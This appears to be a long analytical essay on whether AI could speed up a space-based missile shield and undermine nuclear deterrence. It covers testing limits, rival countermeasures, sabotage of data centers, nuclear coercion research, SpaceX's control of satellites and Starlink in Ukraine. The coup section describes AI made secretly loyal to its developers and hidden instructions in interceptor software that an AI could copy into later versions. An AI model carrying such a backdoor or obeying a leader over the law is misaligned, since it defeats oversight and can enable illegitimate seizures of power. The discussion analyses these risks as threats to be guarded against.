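Making the interceptors could still be a problem. SpaceX builds communications satellites, which don't have to hit a target as interceptors do. The closest existing product is probably the Navy's SM-3 Block IIA, and the Pentagon has typically bought about a dozen a year.

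### What AI can't hurry

Speeding up one part of a program helps only until the other parts dominate. If step *i* normally takes *t<sub>i</sub>* years and AI makes it *s<sub>i</sub>* times faster, then steps done one after another take

$$T = \sum_i \frac{t_i}{s_i}$$

As an invented example, suppose a program would take ten years without AI: four for design and software, two for tests, two for building factories and two for launch. If AI made design and software work ten times faster, the total would fall to 6.4 years, and even if that work were instant, six years would remain. To finish in under four years, the state would also have to roughly halve the time for the other steps. A real program would overlap some of the steps.

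Testing is a good example. Showing that a defense fails less than once in 200 attempts requires 600 straight successes, which would take more than 11 years at one test a week. At two tests a day it would take ten months, but each test uses up an interceptor and a target rocket, and the range has to be prepared each time. Simulations could replace many of the tests, but only for failures that the engineers know how to model.

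AI could probably do more for factories than this suggests. It could design production lines, write instructions for machine tools and predict parts shortages months ahead. But the state would still have to pour concrete, install machinery and find suppliers of rocket propellant, optics and chips. Armed forces are also slow to adopt new technology. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that testing, doctrine and bureaucracy would lag well behind even an overnight breakthrough, especially where a mistake could start a nuclear war.

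The best argument for a fast build-out is that AI could expand industrial capacity. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a scenario in which the United States and China fill their interiors with self-replicating factories. If robots can build factories that make more robots, output could keep doubling. A state that started at 3,180 satellites a year and doubled its output annually would launch 47,700 in four years and complete the Hami fleet early in the fourth year, but it would never complete the fleet if output stayed at 3,180 a year.

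That would change the race more than any improvement in design. It is also the most speculative part of the case, because someone has to build the first robots and factories by ordinary means, and rockets, launch pads and propellant plants would all have to double along with the satellites. Russia would be left behind in such a contest, but the United States would not obviously beat China. Pimpale thinks longer timelines favor China because it has the stronger industrial base.

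### How fast a rival can respond

China's recent nuclear build-up is a useful guide to what a rival can do in a few years. China began one of its three large missile silo fields in 2020 and the other two in 2021, and the Pentagon judged that it had probably finished all 320 silos in 2022. It has been slower to fill them, and had loaded only a little over 100 by 2025. The Pentagon's estimates of China's warheads rose from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 in mid-2024, or about 100 a year.

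Other responses are quicker. India first successfully tested an anti-satellite weapon in 2019, about two years after its government approved the project. In 2008 the US Navy needed only weeks to modify an SM-3 missile and shoot down a failing American spy satellite. The times below for dispersal and stored warheads are rough estimates.

| Response | Likely time | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Disperse launchers, send more submarines to sea | Hours to weeks | Wear on crews and equipment |
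| Cover roads with metal mesh and fabric | Weeks to months | Better sensors may defeat it |
| Load stored warheads onto missiles | Months to a few years | Spare warheads and room on the missiles |
| Develop an anti-satellite missile | Weeks if adapted, about two years if new | Making hundreds of them |
| Dig 320 silos | Under three years | Missiles to fill them |
| Build 400 warheads | About four years | Plutonium and production plants |
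| Develop a fast-burning missile | Eight years for Russia's Topol-M | Design and flight tests |

If the build-out took three to five years, a rival could probably have the first five responses ready in time. New warheads might be ready just before or just after it was finished, and a new missile would be too late unless the rival had already started on it.

Which responses would work depends on the attack. If China added 20 missiles a year to the Hami field, about the rate at which it has been filling silos, an attacker relying on interceptors alone would need nearly 5,000 more each year. But if a first strike destroyed 95 percent of those 20, only one would survive on average, and the attacker would need only about 250 more interceptors. Adding silo-based missiles would therefore do little against a strike combined with interceptors, unless China can launch on warning. Dispersing launchers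 and submarines would work better because it makes the strike less likely to succeed.

Keeping forces dispersed for years is risky. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that launchers that drive faster to avoid detection are more likely to have accidents, and so are forces that cut back on radio messages.

The attacker would respond in turn, and Pimpale works through one such exchange. Radar satellites and cameras find mobile launchers on open roads, so the rival covers remote roads with tunnels of metal mesh and opaque fabric. The attacker then launches satellites that use lasers to detect engine exhaust seeping through the walls. The rival seals the tunnels and filters the exhaust, or switches to electric trucks. By that point, Pimpale argues, the rival has spent a great deal of money and lost much of the freedom to drive launchers on any suitable road, which is what made them useful.

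That is a fair account of the expense, but the timing favors the rival. The mesh takes weeks or months to put up, while the attacker has to design, build and launch a new kind of satellite to see through it. Better AI would shorten the design much more than the building or the launch. It would help the attacker most when software alone was enough, such as when a program could be trained to recognize a new decoy from images the attacker already had.

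Pimpale accepts that building more nuclear weapons would work in the short term, but it might not work later, because AI would keep lowering the leader's costs and the leader would have no reason to stop. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* likewise describes a nuclear arsenal mainly as a way to gain time, which is much less useful to a country without its own AI industry.

Rivals do seem to differ in this way, but a weak state may not need to match the leader's technology to stay dangerous. Russia has about 2,600 warheads in storage and could load some of them onto existing missiles sooner than China could build an equal number of new warheads.

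### Advantages that satellites can't photograph

Rivals can count rocket launches and watch factories go up, but they would have much more trouble noticing that a state had become better at analyzing the pictures and signals it already collects. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that this kind of gain could give a state more time before rivals respond than a hardware build-up would, because they might not know it had happened.

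In the race model, such a gain makes *B* short and *D* long. Suppose a state takes six months to develop software that can find mobile launchers, and its rival learns of this two years after development began. Even if the rival then needs only a month to change its routes and shelters, the attacker has a 19-month window.

The window would be for finding launchers, though, which is only part of the task. Software can't recover the sound of a submarine that no sensor picked up, and rivals would see a fleet of interceptors as soon as the first ones were launched. Secret analysis would be most useful for a surprise attack with existing weapons on a rival with few submarines at sea, but the attacker would have little protection against any launcher it missed.

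Pimpale describes a choice between secrecy and openness. A secret program gives the rival less time to respond, but it depends on spies not discovering it, and it is useful only for an actual attack because it can't frighten the rival into surrender. An open program might persuade the rival to give in, but it allows years for countermeasures. A state could try to combine the two by hiding its advances in analysis software while building interceptors openly. But the rival would see the interceptors and have good reason to disperse its launchers, even if it knew nothing about the software.

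A rival could watch for warning signs in AI itself, since companies publish a good deal about their models, but they may be starting to disclose less. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its assessment, to avoid helping other AI developers.

### Attacking the lead before it becomes an arsenal

A rival that doubted it could protect its weapons in time might try to stop the attacker's AI instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. Under MAIM, fear of sabotage would keep every state from making an aggressive bid for dominance through AI. Each would expect its rivals to use spying and cyberattacks first and, if those failed, to strike its data centers.

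In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the belief used to justify a race to superintelligence, that the winner would gain a decisive advantage, also makes the race likely to cause a war. If the belief is true, the losers would have strong reasons to attack before the race was over. Katzke and Futerman think the great powers would do better to cooperate, if each could trust the others not to race.

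Sabotage would threaten a narrow lead in AI far more than construction already under way. Pimpale estimates that several kinds of cyberattack together could delay the leader by several months, not counting the time lost to tighter security. A six-month delay would wipe out most of a seven-month lead, but would add only 10 to 17 percent to a construction period of three to five years. Once the designs exist, destroying data centers would do little to slow construction, because running an existing model takes far less computing power than training a new one.

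A 2024 incident provides some evidence that sabotage is possible. An intern at the Chinese company ByteDance apparently disrupted colleagues' training runs for months to get more computing power for his own project. Lax security helped him, and Pimpale thinks a government could do much better. But an intelligence service inside an AI company would also want to steal the company's secrets, and it would lose its access if sabotage were discovered. Pimpale expects spies to steal for as long as they can and save sabotage for a moment of real danger.

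Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone as reliably as nuclear weapons do. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that governments can't easily tell how close a rival is to superintelligence, or be confident that sabotage would stop that rival. Unlike a nuclear attack, an AI project passing a dangerous threshold can go unnoticed by outsiders.

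Strikes on data centers again raise the risk of nuclear escalation. Many American data centers are in northern Virginia, and a missile heading there could look like an attempt to kill government leaders in nearby Washington. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose building data centers far from cities, as does Pimpale. This would make a misunderstanding less likely, but the United States would still have to decide how to respond to missiles landing on its territory.

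Leaders might also hesitate because the threat is hard to picture. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that states know what nuclear war looks like, but not what life would be like after another state had won the race to AGI, or whether it would be that bad. That weakens the argument of *The Manhattan Trap*, which is strongest if the losing side is sure of what it stands to lose. A government might tolerate a rival's progress in AI for years and only consider force when interceptors began to reach orbit. By then, attacking data centers would be nearly useless, and the government would have to attack the fleet instead.

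## Would control of orbit give leverage if nuclear deterrence held?

If a rival adapted in time and kept enough missiles to retaliate, the leading state would still have its satellites, its better AI and perhaps a shield that could stop some of those missiles. Strategists have argued since the 1950s about whether such advantages help a state get its way against a nuclear-armed opponent.

### Two cities or twenty

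Once two states can each destroy the other even after being hit, neither can believably threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose, so neither arsenal should give its owner leverage over the other. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a state can still apply pressure by raising the risk that a crisis gets out of control through an accident or a local commander's mistake, for example by putting bombers on alert. In his account, the side that will tolerate more risk wins. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that nuclear superiority doesn't matter once both sides can retaliate.

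Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, put Schelling's idea into a formula. Let *w* be what a state gains by prevailing, *s* what it loses by backing down and *d* what it loses in a nuclear war. Running a risk *r* of war in order to prevail is worth *w*(1 − *r*) − *dr* on average, and backing down is worth −*s*. The largest risk worth running, which Powell calls the state's resolve, is therefore

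$$R = \frac{w+s}{w+d}$$

Powell compares a crisis to an auction in which the bids are risks. The higher bidder wins, but both sides run the risk that the lower bidder was willing to accept. If everyone knew which side would bid more, the other would give in at once, so crises happen only when each side thinks it may be more determined. Even then, states usually stop far below their limits. In Powell's main example, a state that would accept a 10 percent risk for certain victory runs a risk of about 1.5 percent.

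Advocates of damage limitation focus on *d*. If a state expects to lose two cities instead of twenty, *d* is smaller and *R* is larger, so the state can push harder in a crisis. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig uses this argument to support having more warheads than the opponent, and it applies equally to missile defenses.

So both schools can accept the formula but disagree about how much *d* falls. A shield that cuts the loss from twenty cities to two increases resolve a great deal if losing two is a tenth as bad as losing twenty, but changes little if losing two already outweighs almost any prize. In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Kroenig's later book, Charles Glaser criticized Kroenig for measuring damage by counting warheads, cities and deaths.

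The debate over whether the United States should try to limit the damage from a Chinese nuclear attack began before anyone was planning a large orbital defense. In *Should the United States Reject MAD?*, Glaser and Fetter (2016) argued that it should stop trying, because damage limitation was technologically infeasible and would probably make escalation in a crisis more likely. Green and Long replied that damage limitation was far more feasible than Glaser and Fetter claimed and could be vital to American strategy. China's stockpile has since more than doubled, which strengthens Glaser and Fetter's case, while cheaper satellites and better AI strengthen Green and Long's.

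### Do nuclear threats work?

*Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig, 2013) examined 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, with 52 pairings of opponents. States with more nuclear weapons than their opponents were more likely to win, even after Kroenig controlled for conventional strength.

In the same journal issue, Sechser and Fuhrmann reported the opposite. They studied 210 military threats meant to make another state change its behavior or give something up. Nuclear-armed states succeeded with 10 of their 50 threats, or 20 percent, compared with 32 percent for states without nuclear weapons.

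Sechser and Fuhrmann explain this partly by the stakes. A state that demands territory has usually been living without it, so its survival doesn't depend on getting it. Pakistan, for example, badly wants Kashmir but has managed without it for decades, and a nuclear attack to get it would bring sanctions, isolation and perhaps war.

Each side has attacked the other's data. Kroenig (2013) pointed out that neither conventional strength nor the stakes had a significant effect on success in Sechser and Fuhrmann's published results, which makes the data look suspect. Sechser and Fuhrmann replied that the side with more nuclear weapons had won only ten of Kroenig's 20 crises, no better than a coin flip. That comparison is unfair because, by their own count, the side with fewer weapons won only two and the other eight had no winner.

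The ten victories are still weak evidence that nuclear superiority caused them. The United States was among the winners in seven, and it also had the world's strongest navy and largest economy. Some of the ten were successes for deterrence, such as the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, in which China held exercises but didn't attack. Higgins's *Survivability Not Superiority* reanalyzes the data and finds that Kroenig's result doesn't hold up under other reasonable ways of coding the crises and modeling the outcomes.

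Most of the cases in both studies didn't involve a nuclear threat. *Compelling with the Bomb?* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) found nuclear signals in only six of the 50 threats by nuclear-armed states. It then looked for every case since 1945 in which a state had backed a demand for change with an explicit or implied nuclear threat.

| | Cases | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kroenig | 20 crises, 52 pairings | Does the side with more nuclear weapons win? | More often than the other side |
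| Sechser and Fuhrmann | 210 threats, 50 by nuclear states | Do nuclear states get what they demand more often? | No, 20% against 32% |
| Downes and Glaser | 10 nuclear threats | Did the threat plausibly work? | 3 of 10 |

The three successes were against Japan in 1945, over Cuba in 1962 and against China in 1969. In 1969, Soviet officials asked other governments how they would react to a Soviet strike on China's nuclear facilities. China's arsenal was then five years old and tiny, so the inquiries came close to a threat to disarm China. The Soviet Union gained only China's return to talks about their border.

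Downes and Glaser attribute the mixed record to which states stay in a crisis. A weak or half-hearted state usually gives in before anyone mentions nuclear weapons, so the states that remain are evenly matched and the outcome is hard to predict. A nuclear advantage should matter more when it comes as a surprise, as it did to Japan. On this reasoning, a shield built openly over years would help its owner win few crises, because rivals would take it into account before starting one. A state might win more crises by suddenly demonstrating that its AI had located its rivals' launchers.

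*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (Bell and Macdonald, 2019) adds that different crises follow different logics, so results depend heavily on which ones a researcher includes. Three successes in ten cases don't rule out that superiority helps somewhat, but they are evidence against it reliably producing obedience.

### An atomic monopoly and a poor dictatorship

From 1945 to 1949 the United States had a larger advantage than any partial shield could give, since no other country could retaliate with nuclear weapons. In those years the Soviet Union tightened its control of Eastern Europe, and in June 1948 it blocked the roads and railways to West Berlin. The United States supplied the city by air. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949, three months before the first Soviet nuclear test. The American nuclear monopoly may have discouraged Soviet forces from shooting at the aircraft, but it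 didn't prevent the blockade or weaken Soviet control of Poland.

The monopoly was less complete than it sounds, because the United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948 and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. Studies of nuclear monopolies disagree about whether they give a state leverage. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal found that a state with a monopoly was more likely to prevail in a crisis, as Downes and Glaser report. Sechser and Fuhrmann found that such a state had no statistical advantage when it made demands, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*.

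North Korea is the best current example of a weak state that won't give in. The American economy is on the order of a thousand times larger, and the United States has used sanctions and threats for decades to try to stop North Korea's nuclear program. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006 and has built dozens since. Powell's formula helps explain why it resists. A government whose survival is at stake would lose nearly everything by backing down, so it will accept far more risk than a distant power that merely wants it gone.

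Nuclear weapons are only part of the explanation. In 1968, long before it had any, North Korea seized an American spy ship, the *Pueblo*, and held its crew for 11 months until the United States signed an apology. North Korea also had artillery within range of Seoul and a powerful ally in China. A state that dominated orbit would still face these obstacles.

### Where partial success is enough

Control of orbit would be more useful in a conventional war, because a state can win one without destroying every target. If American forces sank 80 percent of a Chinese invasion fleet, the invasion would almost certainly fail.

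Ships are also easier to find than mobile launchers. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, so a ship traveling at 30 km/h needs more than four hours to cross it. If satellites pass over every ten minutes, the ship could be anywhere within about 80 square km by the next pass, an area small enough for an anti-ship missile's own radar to search. Ships also can't hide in tunnels, and a large transport ship is harder to imitate than a truck.

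Denying the other side its satellites would also help, but it would help one side more than the other. China would be fighting near its own coast, where it has radars, aircraft and buried cables. American forces would be coming from Guam, some 2,700 km away, or farther, and would depend much more on satellites. If both sides lost their satellites, the United States would probably suffer more. If only China lost them, it would struggle to aim missiles at American ships far out in the Pacific, although its long-range land radars could still provide rough positions.

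Orbiting interceptors circle the whole planet, so a fleet built to protect the United States would also pass over missiles aimed at its allies. The main difficulty is that the shorter-range missiles that threaten Taiwan or Seoul tend to burn out sooner, which leaves less time to hit them. Allies might still have more trust in an American promise to defend them if keeping it put fewer American cities at risk. Glaser, however, argues in a policy brief on China that the United States can meet its most important commitments in the region without a damage-limiting capability.

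Control of orbit could also give a state power over countries that rely on its satellites. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine and suspended Ukraine's access to some commercial satellite images. It lifted the restrictions within about a week, after Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. The United States had also paused arms deliveries, so satellites were only part of the pressure.

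This kind of leverage is strongest when the other state has no alternative. Today a government that loses access to GPS can use European, Chinese or Russian navigation satellites instead. A state with full orbital supremacy could take those away too, or stop others from launching replacements. But openly threatening to do so would turn many countries against it. And if a private company runs the satellites, a government can use them to pressure the company's customers only as long as the company cooperates.

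Economic pressure can work even on a nuclear power if the issue isn't vital. In 1956 Britain, which already had nuclear weapons, gave up its invasion of Egypt largely because the United States refused to help support the pound. The Soviet Union had also hinted at rocket attacks on Britain, but Downes and Glaser doubt that this made much difference. The British government could survive the loss of the Suez Canal, but the same economic pressure would have been very unlikely to make it give up something vital, such as London.

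### Winning other people's wars

Goldstein and Salib argue that a country with a monopoly on AGI might dominate proxy wars, in which nuclear powers support opposing sides or fight over third countries. By convention, nuclear powers don't make nuclear threats over such wars, so the side with stronger conventional forces can usually expect to win. The leader in AI could therefore start many more of them with little added risk of all-out nuclear war, as long as it left the homelands of nuclear powers alone.

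In their example, an America that has lost the AI race could still deter an invasion of its own territory, but it could hardly threaten nuclear war to stop China from expanding in the South China Sea. It would lose, in their words, "the power to police the globe".

The argument probably overstates how easily military strength wins proxy wars. The United States lost in Vietnam and the Soviet Union lost in Afghanistan, although each had far better weapons than its opponents. Satellites can find a column of tanks, but they are much less useful for finding guerrillas in a village or making a population accept a government. The leading state would do best in wars between regular forces in open country or at sea.

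A rival may not see every war outside its recognized borders as a proxy war. Both governments would have to agree that the stakes were limited, and Beijing might not agree in a war over Taiwan, which it regards as part of China.

### A crisis over Taiwan

Taiwan is widely considered the most dangerous issue between the United States and China (Glaser 2025, *Considering a US-Supported Self-Defense Option for Taiwan*). Suppose China blockades the island and the United States must decide whether to break the blockade.

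Here is an example of Powell's formula with invented numbers. For the United States, winning is worth 2, backing down −3 and nuclear war −98, so its resolve is 5/100, or 5 percent. For China, winning is worth 10, backing down −20 and nuclear war −90, so its resolve is 30/100, or 30 percent. If both governments roughly know each other's resolve, the United States backs down before the risk of nuclear war gets high.

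Now give the United States a shield that reduces the cost of nuclear war by a fraction *e*. Powell replaces *d* with (1 − *e*)*d*, and American resolve becomes

$$R(e) = \frac{5}{2 + 98(1-e)}$$

| Share of the cost of war that the shield removes | Largest risk the United States would run |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 23% |
| 85% | 30% |
| 90% | 42% |
| 95% | 72% |

A shield that prevents half the damage doubles American resolve but leaves it at a third of China's. The United States becomes the more determined side only if the shield prevents more than 85 percent of the damage. Powell, using a fuller model that includes uncertainty, similarly found that the gains are modest unless the defenses are very good.

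Removing 85 percent of the harm is also harder than stopping 85 percent of the warheads. Suppose harm grows with the square root of the number of cities lost, so the first few losses add the most. A shield that stopped 90 percent of warheads would then leave 32 percent of the harm, and American resolve would be 15 percent instead of 42 percent. For American resolve to match China's, the shield would have to stop almost 98 percent of warheads.

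A shield gives the leader more leverage when its rival has less at stake. If the dispute were over a reef for which China would accept only an 8 percent risk, a shield that prevented 38 percent of the damage would be enough, assuming American stakes stayed the same. American stakes would probably be lower too, so the shield would have to prevent more.

American success in the conventional war could raise China's resolve further. Cancian (2024), a report based on 15 wargames of a Chinese invasion, found that the pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when the invasion was close to a defeat that might threaten Communist Party rule. Suppose American satellites help sink the fleet, and the loss China's leaders would suffer by backing down rises from 20 to 50. Their resolve doubles to 60 percent, and the shield now has to prevent almost 94 percent of the harm from war for American resolve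 to match theirs. The wargames suggested that, at that point, diplomacy would do much more than nuclear threats to stop China from gambling on nuclear use.

Targeting from orbit also carries a more direct risk of nuclear escalation. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favors military restraint, warns that China mixes its conventional and nuclear missile forces. An American strike on launchers that threatened ships could destroy nuclear launchers by mistake, and Beijing might think the United States had begun an attack to eliminate its nuclear forces.

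### When the shield looks better than it is

Suppose American leaders believe their shield would prevent 90 percent of the harm their country would suffer in a war, but it would really prevent 50 percent. They are willing to run up to a 42 percent risk of nuclear war, but would accept at most 10 percent if they knew the truth. China's engineers have judged the shield correctly, so Beijing expects Washington to back down at about 10 percent and holds firm. Each government thinks it is the more determined. By the time China learns that it has misjudged Washington, the two have already run a 10 percent risk of nuclear war.

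This mistake is easy to make because nobody can test a shield against a real attack. Powell cites former defense secretary William Perry's view that the system then planned might be 80 to 90 percent effective on the test range but would do much worse in use. A president who heard only the test-range figure would greatly overestimate the shield.

A rival can overestimate how well the shield works. If China did, it might back down, which is what the United States would want. But it might instead conclude that it was about to lose its deterrent, and either give local commanders authority to launch nuclear weapons or attack the interceptors before they were all in place.

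Powell finds that, even if both sides judge the shield correctly, a state with a better shield pushes harder, and this makes an attack on it more likely until the shield is nearly flawless. Suppose the United States would have given way after running a 2 percent risk of attack, but with a shield that stops half of all attacks it holds on until the risk reaches 6 percent. Its chance of being hit rises from 2 to 3 percent. If the shield instead had a 50 percent chance of stopping each missile, at least one missile in a large attack would almost certainly get through, and the chance of being hit would be close to 6 percent.

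### Who would have to give in?

Against Russia or China, the leader could expect to win more disputes over things they value only moderately, and perhaps most wars at sea that stayed conventional. It could not demand their territory or the removal of their governments. That falls well short of a decisive strategic advantage, which would let it impose its will even on those issues.

The smaller gains might add up. A rival that kept losing allies, markets and access to satellites could become too poor to maintain its arsenal or its submarines. But the power that controlled orbit would have to keep succeeding for decades, and the rival could use that time to improve its own AI.

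Smaller nuclear powers are more exposed, but the advantage over them would still be incomplete. If North Korea fired ten missiles at the United States and the shield had a 95 percent chance of stopping each, it would stop all ten only 60 percent of the time. Few presidents would accept a 40 percent chance of losing a city to overthrow Kim Jong Un. Powell thinks small nuclear states will generally be able to deter such an attempt unless the defenses are virtually flawless. North Korea could also fire at Seoul and Tokyo.

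The leverage might come close to dominance over some of the 184 United Nations members that have no nuclear weapons, especially those without a nuclear-armed protector. The leader could watch their armies, disable their communications and cut off services their economies need, and they would have no comparable way to hurt it. It might still have trouble occupying them. The countries most exposed to this pressure would have the strongest reason to get nuclear weapons, and some, such as Japan and South Korea, have the industry to build them within a few years.

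## Who would hold the power: a state, a company or a few people?

If a country dominated others from orbit, the power would belong to whoever could give its satellites orders. An automated system needs few operators, so this could be a very small group. It might be a president and some aides, or just the owner of the company that ran the fleet.

### How an orbital system could help a coup

People who try to seize power illegally need help from many others, some of whom may refuse. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, some of the soldiers he sent to parliament held back, and lawmakers voted against the decree within hours. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of soldiers and officials.

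They worry about three things in particular. A head of state could replace people with AI that obeys the leader instead of the law. Developers could make an AI secretly loyal to them, so that it works normally until it acts on their behalf. Or a few people could have sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

*Obedient AI* matters more as crews shrink. The United States keeps two officers on duty in each of the 45 launch control centers for its silo missiles, or about 90 people. An AI could run a whole interceptor fleet from one room. Suppose each person has an 80 percent chance of obeying an illegal order, independently of the others. The chance that everyone obeys is 1 percent if a plot needs 20 people and 51 percent if it needs three.

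Orbital interceptors may have to fire before people can confer, so engineers have to write the firing rules in advance. Whoever controls the software therefore largely makes the decision, which is why *secret loyalties* are a danger. A hidden instruction could make the fleet ignore certain launches or reject orders from a new government. Testers might never trigger the instruction, and if AI wrote the next version of the software, it could copy the instruction into it.

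Military secrecy could lead to *exclusive access*. If a state hid from its rivals how well it could find their launchers, its own legislators, judges and most of its officers might not know either.

The satellites could also be used to watch the home population. China and the United States lie at similar latitudes, so a fleet in low orbit that covers one without gaps also covers the other. Radar that can track a missile launcher can also track an army convoy leaving its base to defend parliament. Radar can't recognize faces, but AI could combine its tracks with phone records to help identify people. American rules restrict military spying on citizens, but a leader who ignored them could do it without new hardware.

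Plotters who controlled the fleet would still need police, soldiers or robots to hold the capital, because satellites can't arrest people and interceptors built to hit missiles can't attack a crowd. They could use the fleet to cut opponents' satellite links, but landlines would keep working, as they did in Ukraine in 2022. An orbital system would therefore help a leader who already had forces on the ground much more than it would help someone who controlled only the satellites.

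### SpaceX in 2026

SpaceX comes closer than any other company to owning the parts of such a system. Fortune (2026) reports that SpaceX says it has launched more than 80 percent of the mass sent to orbit each year since 2023, about 7,400 tonnes. Much of that was its own Starlink satellites. It had about 9,600 of these in March 2026, or 75 percent of all active satellites that can maneuver, according to the investor Tunguz.

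SpaceX also builds military satellites. In May 2026 it won a $2.29 billion award for communications and the $4.16 billion contract for tracking aircraft, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Wins More Than $6 Billion in Starshield Government Contracts* (2026). (Starshield is the government version of Starlink.) Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX, Anduril Among Companies to Win Golden Dome Contracts* (2026) lists SpaceX among the 12 companies developing prototype orbital interceptors.

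In February 2026 SpaceX acquired xAI, an AI developer founded by SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk. *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026) reported that the AI business had overtaken Starlink by the third quarter. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Musk expected to hold about 82.4 percent of shareholders' votes after the company sold shares to the public, which is enough to choose the whole board.

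One person therefore controls the leading launch company, most of the world's maneuverable satellites and a major AI developer. That isn't the same as controlling a disarming system, because xAI has strong competitors and a contract to build satellites doesn't entitle the builder to decide how an army uses them.

### Starlink in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best evidence of what a private owner can do. On 26 February 2022, two days after Russia invaded, Ukraine's digital minister asked Musk for Starlink on Twitter. Musk replied about ten hours later that the service was on, which was sooner than any government could have supplied anything similar.

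That September, Ukraine sent explosive sea drones toward the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, and the drones lost their connection. Coverage had not reached Crimea, and Musk had refused an urgent Ukrainian request to extend it, according to Walter Isaacson's correction to his 2023 biography of Musk. The book had said that Musk ordered engineers to switch off coverage near the coast. Musk said that agreeing to Ukraine's request would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. He also said that American sanctions ruled out service in Crimea, and that he would have provided it if the president had ordered him to.

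Musk went further later that month, according to a July 2025 Reuters report. Its sources said he told engineers to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine, including some of the Kherson region, where Ukrainian troops were advancing. Soldiers lost contact with their drones, and an attempt to surround a Russian position stalled. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If the report is right, this was a more serious intervention than the one over Crimea, because the company withdrew a service that troops were using in battle.

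In February 2023 SpaceX announced that it had restricted Ukraine's ability to control drones with Starlink. The Pentagon began paying for some of the service that June, which gave the Pentagon a contract it could enforce. In early 2026 SpaceX helped Ukraine block terminals that Russian troops were using without permission.

Musk may have been right to fear escalation in 2022, but neither Kyiv nor Washington had chosen him to make that judgment. A refusal like the one over Crimea could be catastrophic if it came halfway through a disarming attack, with some launchers destroyed and the rest about to fire. A president planning such an attack would want the armed forces to run the network themselves.

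### What a government can do to its contractor

The American government has strong legal powers over a company like SpaceX. The Defense Production Act lets the president make companies fill military orders first. During a war or the threat of one, the Communications Act lets the president take over or close radio stations, which probably covers a satellite network's ground antennas. SpaceX also needs federal licenses to launch rockets and use radio frequencies, as PolicyRisk's *What Space Exploration Technologies Corp told the SEC could break it* points out. Courts can limit these powers, and in 1952 the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War.

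The government can also switch suppliers if it has others. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had dropped SpaceX and two other companies from the group developing software to control the interceptors. The three companies had done poorly at the first milestone, according to trend.at's *Raketenabwehr* (2026). SpaceX is still competing to build interceptor hardware, as Faisal noted in *Pentagon Cuts SpaceX From Golden Dome Interceptor Group* (2026). It also keeps its work on two military satellite networks and on other missile-defense software, according to Kommersant's *Bloomberg* (2026). The Space Force has signed three more agreements worth $615 million for tracking aircraft, partly to bring in more suppliers, according to Space Systems Command's *Space Force accelerates SB-AMTI capabilities with multi-vendor awards*.

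The US government has much less leverage over SpaceX where it has no alternative. During a public quarrel in June 2025, President Trump threatened to cancel Musk's contracts. Musk answered that SpaceX would retire its Dragon capsule, the only American spacecraft then making regular crew flights to the space station. Musk withdrew his threat within hours, and SpaceX kept its main contracts.

Government money is also becoming less important to SpaceX. The company values its Starshield contracts at just over $6 billion across several years, less than half of its $14.6 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone. But it warned investors that government customers might cancel. Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026) argues that Musk's outside entanglements could put SpaceX's government business at risk.

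A government would probably win a long dispute with a company based in its own country, since it can withhold licenses and, in an emergency, send in its own people. In a crisis lasting hours, it would depend on the company's engineers, because nobody else could run the network that quickly. Foreign governments are in a weaker position in both cases. Ukraine's, for example, could only make requests of the company.

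A president and a company's owner who worked together would be more dangerous than either alone, because the government would no longer restrain the company or face refusal from it.

### Outgrowing everyone else

The country that leads in AI might not have to disarm its rivals to dominate them. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leading country could come to produce almost all of the world's output while leaving its rivals alone.

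Normally, two economies that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. But if AI and robots can do all the work, an economy can spend its output on more workers, so a larger economy may also grow faster. Davidson models this with

$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

where *Y*<sub>0</sub> is output at the start and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output. Suppose the leader begins with 60 percent of world output and grows by 10 percent a year, while all the other countries trade as one bloc. The leader's share rises to 67 percent after five years, 86 percent after nine and 98 percent shortly before the tenth. The formula then gives infinite output, so real growth would have to slow before that.

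This works only if the leader starts with more than half of world output, since otherwise the other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson thinks AI could lift that share to around 70 percent if the country gained as much as Britain did in the industrial revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

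Davidson's main reason for doubt is that rivals can copy the leader by stealing designs, taking apart robots and training their own AI on the answers of the leader's AI. American AI companies would also want to sell their services to foreign factories, where most of the world's machines and workers are. Stopping the copying and the sales would take a large, coordinated effort and cost the leader money. Davidson thinks an alliance might make that effort in order to leave authoritarian states behind. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also make it, because it could forbid sales that companies and voters wanted.

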